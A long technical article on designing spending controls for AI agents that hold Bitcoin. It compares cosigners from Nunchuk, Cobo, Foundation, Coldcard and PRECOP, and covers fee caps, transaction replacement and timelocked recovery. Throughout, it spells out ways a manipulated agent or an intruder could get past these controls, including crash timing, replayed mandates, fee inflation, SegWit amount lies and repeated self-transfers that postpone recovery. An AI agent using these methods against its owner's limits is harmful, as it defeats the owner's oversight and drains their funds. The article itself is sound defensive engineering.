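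Suppose the cosigner signs a 30,000-sat payment, sends the signature to the agent and only then adds the amount to the day's total. If its power fails between the last two steps, the agent has a valid signature and the total is still zero. An intruder who controls the cosigner's power, for example through the computer that powers a USB device, could repeat this until the wallet is empty.

A safe cosigner writes the spend to permanent storage, confirms that the write succeeded and then releases the signature. If it crashes between the write and the release, the spend counts against the agent's budget even though no money has left the owner's wallet. The cosigner also has to finish one request before starting the next. If it handles two requests for 30,000 at once, it may check both against the same recorded total of 20,000 and approve each one, even if the two together would exceed the limit.

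The cosigner has to keep its entry for a signed payment even if the payment never appears on the blockchain, because the agent can hold back the signed transaction and broadcast it months later. The transaction remains valid until a different transaction spends one of the same coins. If the agent asks again for a signature it failed to receive, the cosigner can return the stored signature without counting the payment twice.

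Restoring a backup is a problem here, as it was for MuSig2 nonces, because it brings back an out-of-date spending total. A cautious cosigner can treat the budget as fully spent after a restore until a complete period has passed.

The same record can later help the owner work out why a payment went through. Algithami proposes a standard "Policy Decision Record" that would let outsiders audit how different systems applied a policy.

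### Other requests for a signature

A spending limit gives little protection if the same key can sign other requests unchecked. *Letting Untrusted LLMs Sign Bitcoin Batches* (2026), a companion post on PRECOP's agent wallet, lists three requests that produce signatures. A single payment must fit an allowance, and a batch needs the owner's signed permission. The third request sweeps coins from an older type of address that uses the enclave's key without a script tree, and the post lists its authorisation as "None".

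A signature for that address would not be valid at the wallet's main address, which has a different output key. But if the table is accurate, anyone who can reach the signer can take any coins left at the older address.

Requests that move no money can also put funds at risk. On Ethereum and similar systems, a token approval lets someone else's program move the funds later. The custody company Fireblocks lists token approvals in *Transactions not covered by your Policies* among the actions its policy engine does not cover.

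Signed text messages pose a milder version of the problem for Bitcoin wallets. Nodes won't accept a signed message as a transaction, but other software may treat it as permission. PRECOP, for example, accepts one from the owner as approval for a batch. The Coldcard has a separate setting for message signing, and the example policy in its documentation allows it for every key. If an owner kept the PRECOP approval key on a device configured that way, the attached computer could approve its own batches.

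A request for a backup can be even worse, because the backup contains the key. Coinkite, Coldcard's manufacturer, restricts backups, firmware updates and settings changes while a spending policy is in force.

### A cosigner on a vendor's server

Nunchuk's *Open-source Bitcoin agents with bounded authority* (2026) announced two free software packages on 8 April, a command-line wallet program and a set of instructions for AI models on how to use it. The basic wallet requires two of three signatures, with one key each for the owner, the agent and Nunchuk. Nunchuk keeps its "platform key" in a hardware security module and applies the owner's policy before signing with it.

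Everyday payments need signatures from the agent and the platform key. Payments above the limit need the owner's signature instead of the platform key's. The owner and agent can also keep making payments if Nunchuk's server disappears.

These checks work only if the owner's key is kept off the agent's machine. The wallet program can generate keys and store them on the machine where it runs, so an owner who leaves the whole set-up to the agent could end up with two of the three keys there, which is enough to spend without Nunchuk. To avoid this, the owner can create a key elsewhere and give the program only the public part.

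The policy can set a limit per interval, such as 100 dollars a day, and can differ between signers. It can also delay the platform key's signature, for example by an hour. The delay is useful only if the owner hears about the request in time, which Nunchuk's automatic notifications could help with. Version 0.1.2 of the program uses SegWit scripts, and Nunchuk lists Taproot as the "next phase" for its more complex wallets.

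A limit in dollars is convenient for the owner but makes the cosigner depend on a price feed. At 100,000 dollars per bitcoin, a limit of 100 dollars is 100,000 sats. If a faulty feed reports 1,000 dollars, the same limit allows ten million sats. An attacker who can push the reported price down can take more bitcoin without breaking the rule.

The cosigner should get its price from a source that the agent can't influence, preferably from several, and it needs a rule for when they fail. Seashail's *Policy And Approvals* describes one for another agent wallet, a setting that refuses any transaction whose dollar value is unknown. Nunchuk's documentation for the program explains how to set the currency and the interval but doesn't name a price source.

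The running total also depends on when the cosigner converts sats to dollars. Suppose an agent spends 60,000 sats in the morning, when they are worth 60 dollars, and the price then halves. If the cosigner stores only sats and converts them again in the afternoon, the morning's spending counts as 30 dollars, and the agent gets 30 dollars of its budget back. Recording the dollar value at the time of signing prevents this.

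A second cap, set in sats, would also limit losses if the cosigner used a wrong bitcoin price. SSP Wallet, which handles several currencies, lets users cap each one separately in addition to setting overall dollar limits.

Cobo's *Agentic Wallet* (2026) describes a wallet in which the agent and Cobo each hold a share of a signing key, and both must take part in a signature. The owner and Cobo form a second signing pair for large payments and changes to the rules. The owner approves a "pact" for each task, which sets spending caps, permitted addresses and an end date. Cobo claims it is "mathematically impossible" for an agent to exceed these limits. The mathematics prevents the agent from signing without Cobo's share, but Cobo's software still has to read each transaction and apply the caps correctly.

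Cobo also promises that owners can recover the full key from their own backed-up share if the company goes offline. One share of a strict two-of-two isn't enough to recover the key, so the backup must contain something more. Cobo says it supports more than 80 blockchains, but Bitcoin isn't among the eight it names.

### A cosigner on the owner's desk

Foundation's *Nunchuk Agent Signer* (2026, last updated in July) is a proof of concept that puts the cosigner's key on a Passport Prime, a hardware wallet with its own screen. The agent runs Nunchuk's wallet program and sends each PSBT to the device. The main design uses a two-of-two SegWit script that requires both the agent and the Passport to sign, but lets the Passport spend alone after about 30 days.

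The device has caps per payment, per day, per week, per session and over the wallet's lifetime. It signs automatically if a payment is within every active cap, and otherwise waits for the owner to tap the screen. If the owner adds a list of permitted addresses, a payment to any other address always needs a tap.

The device saves each spend to an append-only ledger before it releases the signature. Payments the owner approves by hand also count towards the caps, so one large approved purchase can use up the agent's automatic budget.

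Two of the five layers, the daily and weekly caps, don't currently work on the device. Foundation has paused them because the hardware has no trustworthy clock. The device could get the date from the agent's computer, but an intruder on that computer could supply a later date to get around the caps.

The session and lifetime caps still apply because they need no clock, but they are a poor replacement for a daily limit. Suppose the owner sets a lifetime cap of 500,000 sats for an agent that normally spends 20,000 a day. The agent reaches it after 25 days, and every later payment needs a tap unless the owner raises the cap. An attacker could spend the same 500,000 in an afternoon if the session cap allowed it. The owner should therefore set the lifetime cap no higher than they could afford to lose at once.

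Foundation reports that 54 unit and integration tests pass and that the whole process, from the agent to the broadcast payment, works on testnet4, a Bitcoin test network whose coins have no value. It has also verified everyday signing on the physical device. The developer's own tests mainly show that the parts work together, and are weaker evidence of how well the policy would withstand an attack.

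A two-of-three version adds Nunchuk's platform key so that the agent can keep spending while the Passport is off. This weakens the Passport's caps, because either cosigner can approve the agent's payments. If each allows 50,000 sats and counts only the payments it signs, the agent can spend 100,000 sats. The owner would have to divide the intended budget between the two cosigners, or have each check the blockchain for payments the other has signed.

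The Coldcard's HSM mode is an older, general-purpose feature. The owner uploads a policy file and approves it on the device's screen, and the Coldcard then signs unattended until someone switches it off. The limits in the running example would look like this:

`{"period": 1440, "rules": [{"max_amount": 40000, "per_period": 50000}]}`

The period is set in minutes and can't exceed three days, which rules out a weekly limit. If there are several rules, the device applies the first one that the transaction satisfies. Each rule has its own total, so an agent that has reached the limit under one rule may still be able to spend under the next. An empty rule, `{}`, allows any transaction, so putting one at the end of the list would cancel all the limits above it.

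The Coldcard has no real-time clock either, but it can measure how much time has passed since a period began. If the owner has set the device to start directly in HSM mode, it treats the whole budget as spent after a restart until a full period has passed, so an attacker can't get a fresh budget by cutting the power. Foundation could perhaps use the same approach to bring back a daily cap.

The device also logs itself out after more than 100 refused transactions, which makes it harder to discover the rules by trial and error. Coldcard's *HSM Mode* advises owners to assume that the attached computer may be compromised someday. It recommends a limit of about one bitcoin a day, far more than most agents would need, and a list of only one or two permitted addresses. (The page also carries a notice about a security update, which tells owners to check whether they need to move to a new seed.)

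Under Nunchuk's instructions, the Coldcard protects the agent's own key, and the AI model installs the unrestricted policy unless the user asks for limits. An intruder on the agent's machine can't copy the key, but under this policy can have the Coldcard sign any transaction from the registered wallet. The platform key must then enforce every limit. An owner who wants the Coldcard to act as a second check has to ask for limits. Coldcard also offers a separate co-signing feature, which adds a key with its own spending policy to a multisignature wallet.

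### A cosigner in an enclave

An enclave can run on a rented server and, in principle, keep the server's operator from accessing the key. It can also produce an attestation, which is evidence of what code it is running. *Confidential Script*, an August 2025 proposal, uses enclaves to try out spending rules that Bitcoin doesn't yet support.

PRECOP applies this idea to AI agents. In the first post, dated 3 April 2026, Laz1m0v describes an enclave on Amazon's cloud that checks each PSBT with a program written in Simplicity and signs only if the program returns true. Simplicity is a language for spending conditions. Unlike Script, it can read the amount and destination of every output, but Bitcoin has not adopted it. Laz1m0v says that nodes do not enforce the program's result.

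Laz1m0v stresses that the enclave contains the actual Simplicity evaluator, the same software a node would run if Bitcoin adopted the language. The companion post, published eight days later, covers the layer an agent would use. Its introduction repeats the claim about Simplicity, but a later passage explains that this layer's checks are ordinary Rust code. The Simplicity version exists there only as pseudocode, and the script that should contain the spending limit is a placeholder. According to the post, the Rust code applies the same rules but without the formal guarantees Simplicity would provide.

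Because of this gap, the first post's claims about formal verification don't extend to the agent wallet. The gap alone doesn't make the wallet unsafe, since ordinary code can enforce a limit. The tests in the first post don't show whether the wallet is safe either, because they ran on Mutinynet, another test network, and mostly concern trading and lending, for example 1,000 randomised swaps.

A more serious limitation is that the agent wallet is not a two-of-two. The agent has no key, and ordinary payments through the key path need only a signature from the enclave's key, which is the internal key. A thief who obtained that key could take everything without involving the agent or the owner.

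This also undermines the upgrade Laz1m0v hopes for, in which nodes would enforce the Simplicity rules themselves. Those rules would be in the script tree, and the enclave's key could still bypass them through the key path. The project would first have to close that path, as the script design does with N.

The agent wallet's owner has a separate recovery key that works on its own with no delay, so whoever steals it can spend immediately. In the first post, control instead passes to a group of administrators after 144 blocks.

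The most distinctive part of the agent wallet is the signed permission for a batch, which the project calls a "Master Mandate". It works as follows:

1. The agent proposes up to 25 transactions that create or transfer tokens. Its software writes the number of transactions, the asset, the destination address and the feerate to a file.
2. The owner reads the file and signs it with an ordinary Bitcoin wallet.
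3. The enclave checks the signature against the owner's public key.
4. The enclave builds and signs all the transactions itself, each one spending the change from the one before.

The agent never supplies the finished transactions, so it can't hide an extra output or redirect the change, which is an advantage over approving PSBTs one at a time. But the owner has to read the destination carefully, because the file comes from the untrusted side. The verification code in the post checks who signed the mandate but doesn't appear to check whether it has been used before. Unless the enclave records used mandates elsewhere, the agent could resubmit one and run the batch twice.

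A single payment only has to fit under the allowance and doesn't need a mandate. The published code checks each transaction against the allowance separately and keeps no running total, so a manipulated agent could make one small payment after another.

It is also unclear how much of the demonstration ran inside a real enclave. The post's batch software stops and restarts the signer with an ordinary operating-system command, which suggests both ran on the same machine. The project says it intends the isolated version for production.

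The five designs compare as follows, with the last column drawn from the makers' own accounts:

| Design | Who holds which key | What the network enforces | What software enforces | What the makers report testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nunchuk two-of-three | Owner, agent and Nunchuk hold one each | Any two of the three signatures | Nunchuk's server applies dollar limits and signing delays | Public release; no results for the limits in the launch post |
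| Cobo Agentic Wallet | Agent and Cobo hold one pair of shares, owner and Cobo another | One valid signature | The signing protocol requires both shares; Cobo's systems apply the pact | No test results in its description |
| Foundation Passport Prime, two-of-two | Agent holds one, Passport the other | Both signatures, or Passport's alone after about 30 days | Passport applies the payment, session and lifetime caps; daily and weekly caps are paused | 54 tests, full runs on testnet4, everyday signing on hardware |
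| Coldcard HSM mode | Coldcard holds one; the others depend on the wallet | Whatever the wallet's script requires | Coldcard applies the policy file | Released product feature; the documentation gives no test results |
| PRECOP agent wallet | Enclave holds the spending key, owner a recovery key, agent none | The enclave's signature, or the owner's | Rust code checks the allowance and the mandate | Batches of 25 transactions; the Mutinynet tests cover the wider system |

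## Why must the cosigner limit miner fees, and how?

A limit on payments doesn't limit what the owner can lose, because the miner collects whatever a transaction neither pays out nor returns. Suppose the agent's wallet holds one coin of 1,000,000 sats, the cosigner allows 50,000 sats a day, and the agent asks to pay a seller 20,000. The request could take either of these forms:

| | With change | Without change |
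|---|---|---|
| Coin spent | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Payment to the seller | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Change | 978,000 | 0 |
| Miner fee | 2,000 | 980,000 |
| Net outflow | 22,000 | 1,000,000 |

A cosigner that adds up only the payments to outside addresses gets 20,000 sats in both cases and signs. It should limit net outflow instead, which is the value of the wallet's coins that a transaction spends minus the value it verifiably returns to the wallet:

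N = I − C

Here I is the total of the wallet's coins that the transaction spends, and C is the total of the outputs that the cosigner has confirmed as change. If P is the total of the outside payments and F is the miner fee, N also equals P + F. With a 50,000-sat limit on N, the cosigner signs the version with a change output and refuses the version without one.

This rule also fails safely, because if the cosigner doesn't recognise an output as change, N goes up and the result is a refusal instead of a loss. Requiring a change output would not work, because some legitimate transactions have none. If a coin holds 22,100 sats and the payment and fee take 22,000, the last 100 sats are too small to be worth a separate output, and wallet software normally leaves them to the miner.

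### Who gains from an oversized fee

An attacker can arrange to collect an oversized fee, whereas one caused by a bug is usually just wasted because the sender doesn't know who will mine the transaction. A manipulated agent can send the signed transaction privately to one miner instead of broadcasting it, and the miner can keep it until they find a block. A miner with a thousandth of the network's computing power finds one about once a week on average, and the cosigner's signature doesn't expire in the meantime.

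Researchers have found this weakness in Lightning software. Harding (2024) disclosed that old versions of all four major Lightning programs accepted a series of operations that could let a miner steal up to 98% of a channel's funds. The programs' developers have since tightened the limits on fees. Riard (2023), in *A security review of Validating Lightning Signer architecture and code*, examined VLS, a program that holds a Lightning node's keys and checks each request before signing. He found it highly exposed to an attacker who could mine a single block, however long that took.

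### How PRECOP counts outputs

PRECOP's agent wallet, the enclave design described earlier, shows how easily a policy can miss the fee. *Letting Untrusted LLMs Sign Bitcoin Batches* includes an excerpt of the code that checks transactions. It puts each output into one of four categories:

- Metadata, such as a token instruction, must carry zero sats. The code rejects the transaction otherwise.
- Change goes to the same script as the coin being spent, and doesn't count towards the allowance.
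- A protocol fee goes to the project's own treasury address, which is fixed in the program. It doesn't count towards the allowance either, but the code refuses any such output above 50,000 sats.
- Every other output is an external spend. The code adds these up and compares the total with the allowance.

The miner fee fits none of these categories because it isn't an output. The excerpt never subtracts the outputs from the inputs and shows no cap on the miner fee. With an allowance of 50,000 sats, the code shown would count 20,000 sats for each transaction in the example and accept both. The excerpt is only part of the program, so a fee check may exist elsewhere.

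The 50,000-sat cap covers only the protocol fee, although the post presents it as protection against inflated fees. It also applies to each output separately, so three outputs of 50,000 sats to the treasury would pass without using any of the allowance. An outside attacker would gain nothing, but the owner would lose 150,000 sats.

Batches are safer in this respect, because the enclave builds the transactions and calculates the change itself:

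change = input − (546 + 1,337 + 160 × feerate)

The 546 sats go with the token to its destination, the 1,337 sats are the protocol fee, and 160 vB is a flat estimate of the transaction's size. At 10 sats/vB, each transaction costs 3,483 sats, and a full batch of 25 costs 87,075 sats.

The agent can still propose a bad feerate, because its software writes the mandate that the owner signs. The published signing loop only checks that the coin is large enough. At 1,000 sats/vB, the same batch would cost about four million sats. The mandate also states a total cost, but the loop uses the feerate and doesn't check it against that total. A manipulated mandate could therefore show a low total beside a very high feerate, so the owner has to check the feerate.

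### Formulas for a fee limit

A limit on net outflow caps the total loss, but it lets the fee use up the whole allowance. An agent could pay a seller 1,000 sats and a miner 49,000. The cosigner therefore needs a separate limit on the fee as well. In the formulas below, V is the transaction's size in vB:

| Limit | Formula | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute fee | F ≤ 2,000 sats | Many small transactions; also blocks large or urgent ones |
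| Feerate | F / V ≤ 50 sats/vB | Transactions padded to a larger size |
| Share of the payment | F ≤ 10% of P | Large fees on large payments; also blocks small payments |
| Total fees per day | Sum of F ≤ 10,000 sats | One transaction that uses the whole day's budget |
| Net outflow per day | Sum of N ≤ 50,000 sats | A fee far larger than the payment |

A feerate cap doesn't by itself limit the total fee, because the agent can make the transaction larger. An ordinary payment from the MuSig2 wallet, with one input, a payment output and a change output, is 154 vB, so a cap of 50 sats/vB limits its fee to 7,700 sats. If the agent adds data outputs, or splits the change into more than two hundred tiny outputs, the transaction can reach 10,000 vB and the permitted fee rises to 500,000 sats. Riard's review reported this problem in VLS, where an attacker could inflate both the weight (another measure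 of transaction size) and the feerate to raise the total fee. A feerate check alone had not been enough, since VLS had compared a channel partner's proposed feerate with a maximum since before its production release, according to a developer's reply in *Disclosure*, the discussion of Harding's report.

Capping the fee at a percentage of the payment suits an agent whose payments are similar in size. A 10% cap allows a fee of 2,000 sats on a 20,000-sat payment. On a 1,000-sat payment it allows only 100 sats, which is less than 1 sat/vB, so miners may ignore the transaction for a long time. The cap also prevents the agent from merging small coins into a larger one, because such a transaction pays nobody and its allowed fee is therefore zero.

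A daily limit reduces the damage from repeated transactions, but a manipulated agent can use it up early and block the owner's real payments for the rest of the day. That is much less harmful than an empty wallet. A sensible policy would combine a daily limit on net outflow with limits on both the feerate and the absolute fee. The owner could approve occasional exceptions by hand.

### Fee caps in Bitcoin Core and VLS

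Bitcoin Core's default feerate cap is too high to protect an agent's wallet. The cap is 10,000 sats/vB, as developers established in the March 2024 discussion *100,000 ṩ/vB is excessive as a sanity check on feerate*. Without a change output, the example transaction takes up only 111 vB. Its fee of 980,000 sats is therefore about 8,800 sats/vB, which Bitcoin Core would accept.

A lower setting on the owner's node wouldn't help much either. The node applies the cap when someone submits a transaction to it, and by then both signatures exist. The agent can submit the transaction through another node or give it directly to a miner.

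The wider network doesn't protect owners by rejecting transactions with large fees. *validation*, a 2020 change to Bitcoin Core, moved the check for absurd fees out of the mempool, a node's store of unconfirmed transactions, and into the software that submits transactions. In the discussion of that change, Riard argued that the check belongs with the other user protections that run before a wallet authorises a spend. He also pointed out that an absurd fee may be deliberate, since a Lightning user whose channel partner cheats may prefer to spend the disputed money on fees before the cheater can take it.

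VLS comes closer to what a cosigner needs, because it checks before signing. Its source code on docs.rs calculates a lower bound for the transaction's weight and uses it to check the feerate. Underestimating the weight makes the feerate look higher than it is, so the check becomes stricter. The code then adds an amount it calls "non-beneficial" to a running total for fees, and raises a policy error if the total would exceed the limit.

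The default limit is 1,000,000 sats per day, according to docs.rs' *lightning_signer/policy/mod.rs*. The same file sets a maximum transaction size of 32 × 1,024, which restricts padding. That daily limit may be reasonable for a Lightning node that opens large channels, but it would allow the entire 980,000-sat fee in the agent example, and only the feerate check could prevent the loss. The operator can also configure VLS to treat a policy error as a warning, so that it logs the problem and continues.

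### How the cosigner knows the input amounts

The cosigner calculates net outflow from the coin values in the PSBT, which the agent's computer prepares. An attacker could claim that the 1,000,000-sat coin holds only 22,000 sats. The transaction without change would then appear to pay the seller 20,000 sats and the miner 2,000.

With Taproot, an attacker who lies about a coin's amount doesn't get a usable signature, because nodes check the signature against the real amount and find it invalid.

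The older SegWit format (v0) has a gap. Each signature covers the amount of the coin it spends, but not the amounts of the other coins in the transaction. An attacker can exploit this with two coins, X and Y, of 500,000 sats each:

1. The agent prepares a transaction that spends both coins, pays 20,000 sats to a seller and returns 498,000 as change. The real fee is 482,000.
2. It sends the cosigner a PSBT with the correct amount for X, but claims that Y holds 20,000. The inputs appear to total 520,000 and the fee appears to be 2,000. The cosigner's signature for X is valid, and its signature for Y is not.
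3. It sends the same transaction again with the correct amount for Y and a false 20,000 for X. This time the signature for Y is valid.
4. It combines the two valid signatures with its own and broadcasts the transaction.

The cosigner has seen a net outflow of 22,000 sats twice, which fits within the 50,000-sat limit. The wallet has lost 502,000.

A cosigner can prevent this by requiring the full earlier transaction that created each coin. That transaction must hash to the ID stated in the new transaction's input, so an attacker can't alter the amount. The cosigner could instead look up the coins on its own node. Nunchuk's wallet program and Foundation's two-of-two both use SegWit scripts, so their cosigners need one of these safeguards. Taproot prevents this because a signature of the default type covers all the input amounts.

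Taproot's protection works only if the cosigner computes the signature hash itself, from the amounts it has checked. If it accepted a hash from the agent, the policy check could use one set of amounts and the signature another. Laz1m0v explains that PRECOP's enclave recalculates the hash internally for this reason. The enclave still takes the data about each coin from outside software. Laz1m0v is considering adding Utreexo proofs, which are short proofs that a coin is in the current set of unspent coins and would let the enclave reject false data immediately. Without them, an attacker can waste the agent's budget on signatures that nodes will reject.

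### When the agent raises a fee

If a payment doesn't confirm, the agent can ask for a replacement that pays a higher fee. Nodes require each replacement to raise the feerate by a minimum step, which Bitcoin Core node operators set with -incrementalrelayfee, an option listed in docs.rs' *Crate bitcoin_policy*. Only one version can confirm, because they all spend the same coin.

Suppose the original payment has a net outflow of 22,000 sats and the replacement raises the fee from 2,000 to 5,000. If the cosigner counts the replacement as a new spend, its daily total rises to 47,000 sats, although at most 25,000 can leave the wallet. VLS appears to count this way, since its published check adds the full amount for every on-chain transaction and makes no exception for replacements. This method is safe, but a few fee increases can use up the day's budget.

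The cosigner can instead treat the replacement as a revision and count only the most expensive version it has signed, here 25,000 sats. It must not lower the total if a later version is cheaper, because the agent still has the expensive one and can give it to a miner.

The cosigner must also make sure that only one version can confirm. Suppose the original spends coin X, a second version spends X and Y, and a third spends only Y. The second version conflicts with each of the others, but the original and the third can both confirm because they share no coin. The cosigner can prevent this by requiring every version to spend all the coins of the original. If a request leaves one out, the cosigner should count it as a new payment.

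Repeated fee increases can empty the wallet if the cosigner limits only the size of each step. If each replacement may double the fee, a fee of 2,000 sats reaches 512,000 after eight steps. A limit on net outflow stops the increases much earlier. With a 20,000-sat payment and a 50,000-sat limit, the cosigner accepts fees of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 sats but rejects 32,000, which would bring the total to 52,000.

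The cosigner needs its own record of the previous fee for the same reason. A report from Immunefi, a platform for security audits, describes a flaw in sBTC, a system in which a group of signers jointly controls users' deposited bitcoin. One participant, the coordinator, sent the others the feerate and the last fee, and the signers didn't check either number. A dishonest coordinator could make depositors pay fees orders of magnitude too high by inflating the feerate or sending a false last fee.

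The agent can also speed up a payment by spending its unconfirmed change in a second transaction with a high fee, since a miner has to include the first transaction to collect the fee from the second. Both transactions confirm, so the cosigner must count both fees. Raising the example payment from 13 to 30 sats/vB this way costs about 5,950 sats, using a 111 vB transaction that returns the change to the wallet, while a replacement adds only about 2,600 sats to the fee.

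### When the cap is too low

A strict fee cap can prevent the agent from paying at all. For the 154-vB payment, a cap of 2,000 sats allows at most about 13 sats/vB. In the script design, the same payment takes about 205 vB, so the cap allows less than 10 sats/vB. If miners fill their blocks with transactions that pay 30 sats/vB, either payment could wait for days.

A stalled payment can lead to a loss. If the seller complains, the agent may pay again from a different coin, but the original payment can still confirm later, in which case the owner pays twice.

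Lightning provides extensive data on what happens when software fixes a fee in advance. Kumar (2026), in *What Does It Cost to Force-Close a Lightning Channel?*, traced about 974,000 channel closures from January 2018 onwards. In 2023, 18.2% of the transactions that return an expired payment to its sender confirmed more than 40 blocks (over six hours) late. During fee spikes, the share was 30.5% in an older type of channel and 20.6% in a newer type that lets users raise fees later. Few of these delays led to the loss of the payment itself, and Kumar counted only 38 payments that forwarding nodes had lost since 2021.

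Kumar also found the opposite problem in calm markets, where channels with fees fixed in advance overpaid. A cap high enough for a fee spike also lets the agent overpay in a quiet week. Kumar describes 2025 and 2026 as low-fee years, so a cap that worked in recent tests may be too low for the next spike.

A cap can instead follow the market:

F ≤ the smaller of k × r × V and F_max

Here r is the cosigner's own estimate of the current feerate, k is a margin such as 1.5, and F_max is a fixed ceiling. If r is 30 sats/vB, the 154-vB payment may have a fee of up to 6,930 sats. If F_max is 10,000 sats, the fee can't exceed that even when a faulty estimate puts r at 3,000 sats/vB. The Immunefi report suggests accepting a feerate within, for example, 20% of the signer's own. That may be too narrow for an agent's wallet, because feerates can move by more than 20% between two estimates, and the cosigner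 would then refuse honest payments.

The cosigner must not rely on the agent for its fee-rate estimate. PRECOP's fee-rate tool runs outside the enclave and queries a public service, which is fine for preparing a transaction but not for deciding whether its fee is reasonable. LND, Lightning Labs' node software, can get estimates from either a local Bitcoin Core node or a third party, according to Bitcoin Optech (2025). A cosigner on a server could run its own node or take the median of estimates from several outside services, so that one faulty or dishonest service can't set the cap alone.

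Limiting fees is harder for a hardware device on the owner's desk, because it may receive all its data through the agent's computer. A fee estimate from that computer is no more trustworthy than the date that Foundation decided not to accept from the same source. The device can instead apply a fixed fee cap to everyday payments and ask the owner to approve any higher fee on its screen. When fees rise above the cap, the agent's payments must wait until the owner is available.

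## How does timelocked recovery return the money to the owner?

Timelocked recovery gives the owner a key that can spend a coin alone once the coin has stayed in place for a set time, such as 30 days. It works even if the agent and the cosigner have both disappeared. But the wait starts again whenever a coin moves, so an agent that keeps moving the coins can postpone recovery.

### Passport Prime's condition, piece by piece

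Foundation publishes the spending condition for its two-of-two wallet, in which the Passport hardware wallet is the cosigner:

`wsh(or_d(multi(2, agent, prime), and_v(v:pk(prime), older(N))))`

N is 4,320 blocks, or about 30 days. The condition uses Miniscript, a structured way to write a subset of Bitcoin scripts so that software can analyse them (Wuille, Poelstra and colleagues, 2023, *Proposed BIP text for Miniscript*).

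| Piece | Meaning |
|---|---|
| wsh(…) | The address contains a hash of the script, and the spender reveals the script (SegWit) |
| or_d(X, Y) | Try X first; if it fails, Y must succeed |
| multi(2, agent, prime) | Both the agent and the Passport must sign |
| and_v(X, Y) | X and Y must both succeed |
| v:pk(prime) | The Passport's recovery key must sign |
| older(4320) | The coin must be at least 4,320 blocks old |

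With A for the agent's key, C for the Passport's everyday key and R for its recovery key, this becomes the following script:

`2 A C 2 CHECKMULTISIG IFDUP NOTIF R CHECKSIGVERIFY 4320 CHECKSEQUENCEVERIFY ENDIF`

In an everyday payment, the agent and the Passport supply their signatures, the first check returns 1, and the script skips everything between NOTIF and ENDIF. In a recovery, the spender leaves those two signatures blank, so the check returns 0 and the script then requires R's signature and a coin that is old enough.

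The recovery key, R, comes from a second account on the same Passport that holds the cosigner's key. The Passport always requires approval on its screen before a recovery, even when the amount is within its spending caps.

Bitcoin Optech reports on a draft standard for cosigner policies that requires every wallet to have at least one spending path that needs no cosigner. A wallet with a separate key for the owner, like the earlier Taproot designs, meets that rule more clearly than Foundation's wallet does.

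As of July 2026, Foundation had verified everyday signing on hardware but not the recovery sweep. Foundation's *Liana Signer*, another app for the same device, also handles timelocked recovery conditions, but that doesn't show that the agent wallet's recovery works.

### The same wallet in Taproot

A Taproot version follows the earlier MuSig2 design, with recovery as the only leaf:

`tr(musig(agent,prime)/0/*,and_v(v:pk(recovery/0/*),older(4320)))`

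SigVault's *Taproot Spending Paths* documents wallet software with this kind of layout, where each recovery leaf has its own timelock. In its example, any two of three family members can spend after 52,560 blocks, or about a year. A company could do the same with three managers, so a thief would need two of their keys.

By the size calculation used earlier, each coin spent from Foundation's SegWit wallet takes about 107 vB in an everyday payment and about 89 vB in a recovery. The Taproot version takes 57.5 vB in an everyday payment and 76 vB in a recovery. Every payment from the SegWit wallet also publishes the whole script, so observers can see that a single key can take the coins after 30 days. Taproot reveals the recovery leaf only if the owner uses it.

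Support for the Taproot version may be harder to find. *Automatically Refresh Liana Inheritance Timelocks with Payjoin* (Sabouri, 2025) explains that Liana, an open-source wallet built around timelocked recovery, uses SegWit by default because few hardware wallets handle such Taproot scripts.

### When the wait begins

Every transaction input contains a sequence number. *Relative lock-time using consensus-enforced sequence numbers* (Friedenbach, BtcDrak and colleagues, 2015) specifies how this number can delay a transaction. If an input's sequence number is 4,320, miners can't include the transaction until 4,320 blocks after the block that confirmed the coin being spent. The rule applies only to transactions of version 2 or later.

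Script can't look up a coin's age, so it checks the age indirectly by requiring a high enough sequence number, according to *CHECKSEQUENCEVERIFY*, the standard for the instruction behind older(). A coin confirmed in block 950,000 can be recovered in block 954,320 at the earliest. If the owner broadcasts the recovery transaction too soon, nodes reject it with the error "non-BIP68-final", according to SigVault.

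Each coin has its own waiting period. Suppose the owner deposits two coins on 1 March, a working coin of 400,000 sats for payments and a reserve of 600,000, with a 30-day timelock:

| Date | Event | Recovery of working coin opens | Recovery of reserve opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | A block confirms both deposits | 31 March | 31 March |
| 20 March | The agent pays a seller and gets change | 19 April | 31 March |
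| 31 March | The reserve has stayed put for 30 days | 19 April | Open |
| 10 April | The agent pays another seller | 10 May | Open |
| 12 April | An intruder on the agent's machine merges both coins at a new address in the wallet | 12 May | 12 May |
| 10 May | The intruder moves the merged coin within the wallet | 9 June | 9 June |

The payment on 20 March spends the working coin and creates a new one as change, which the owner cannot recover for 30 days. Each new payment restarts this wait, so regular payments keep delaying recovery of the change. If the agent's machine fails on 21 March, the owner can recover the reserve ten days later but has to wait until 19 April for the change.

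### An agent that postpones recovery

The intruder's transfers in April and May pay no outsider, so the wallet loses only the miner fee, which comes out of the owner's coins. At 3 sats/vB, moving one coin costs 333 sats. If the cosigner automatically approves transfers back to the wallet, the intruder can repeat this every month and keep the owner from recovering the money.

The April transfer also closed the reserve's recovery path, which had been open for 12 days. According to lianabitcoin, moving a coin in Liana restarts its timelock even after it has expired, as long as the recovery key hasn't yet swept the coin.

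Lightning researchers have encountered the same problem. *Contract-level Relative Timelocks (or, let's talk about ancestry proofs and singletons)* (Sanders, 2025) describes a channel design in which every confirmed update restarts the timelock. Sanders doubts that storing the elapsed time in each new coin would work under Bitcoin's current rules, partly because a dishonest party could understate it.

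The most useful remedy is a freeze switch that lets the owner order the cosigner to stop signing. If the cosigner is a Passport on the owner's desk, the owner can simply turn it off. A remote cosigner needs an authenticated command that the agent can't reverse. If the owner freezes the wallet on 15 May, the coin that moved on 10 May should become recoverable on 9 June.

A freeze doesn't cancel transactions that the cosigner has already signed. The intruder could have had the cosigner sign another transfer on 10 May and waited until 8 June to broadcast it, which would postpone recovery until 8 July. The intruder could also have prepared a chain of transfers, each spending the output of the one before, and broadcast one a month.

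The cosigner can prevent such chains by signing only for confirmed coins. The intruder may then still hold one signed transfer of the current coin, but can't get a signature to spend the coin that transfer creates. The longest wait after a freeze is therefore almost twice the timelock, or about 60 days here.

An intruder can keep restarting the recovery wait even if the cosigner limits self-transfers. If the cosigner refused to move a coin within the wallet until it was 20 days old, the intruder could still move it every 29 days. Banning self-transfers altogether wouldn't help either, because a tiny payment to a permitted seller restarts the wait on all the change.

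A better rule would have the cosigner stop signing unless the owner checks in regularly, for example every 30 days. An intruder then couldn't keep postponing recovery while the owner is away, but the agent's payments would stop if the owner forgot to check in. The cosigner could also keep the reserve out of everyday payments and require the owner's approval to move it, so that an intruder could postpone recovery only for the working coin.

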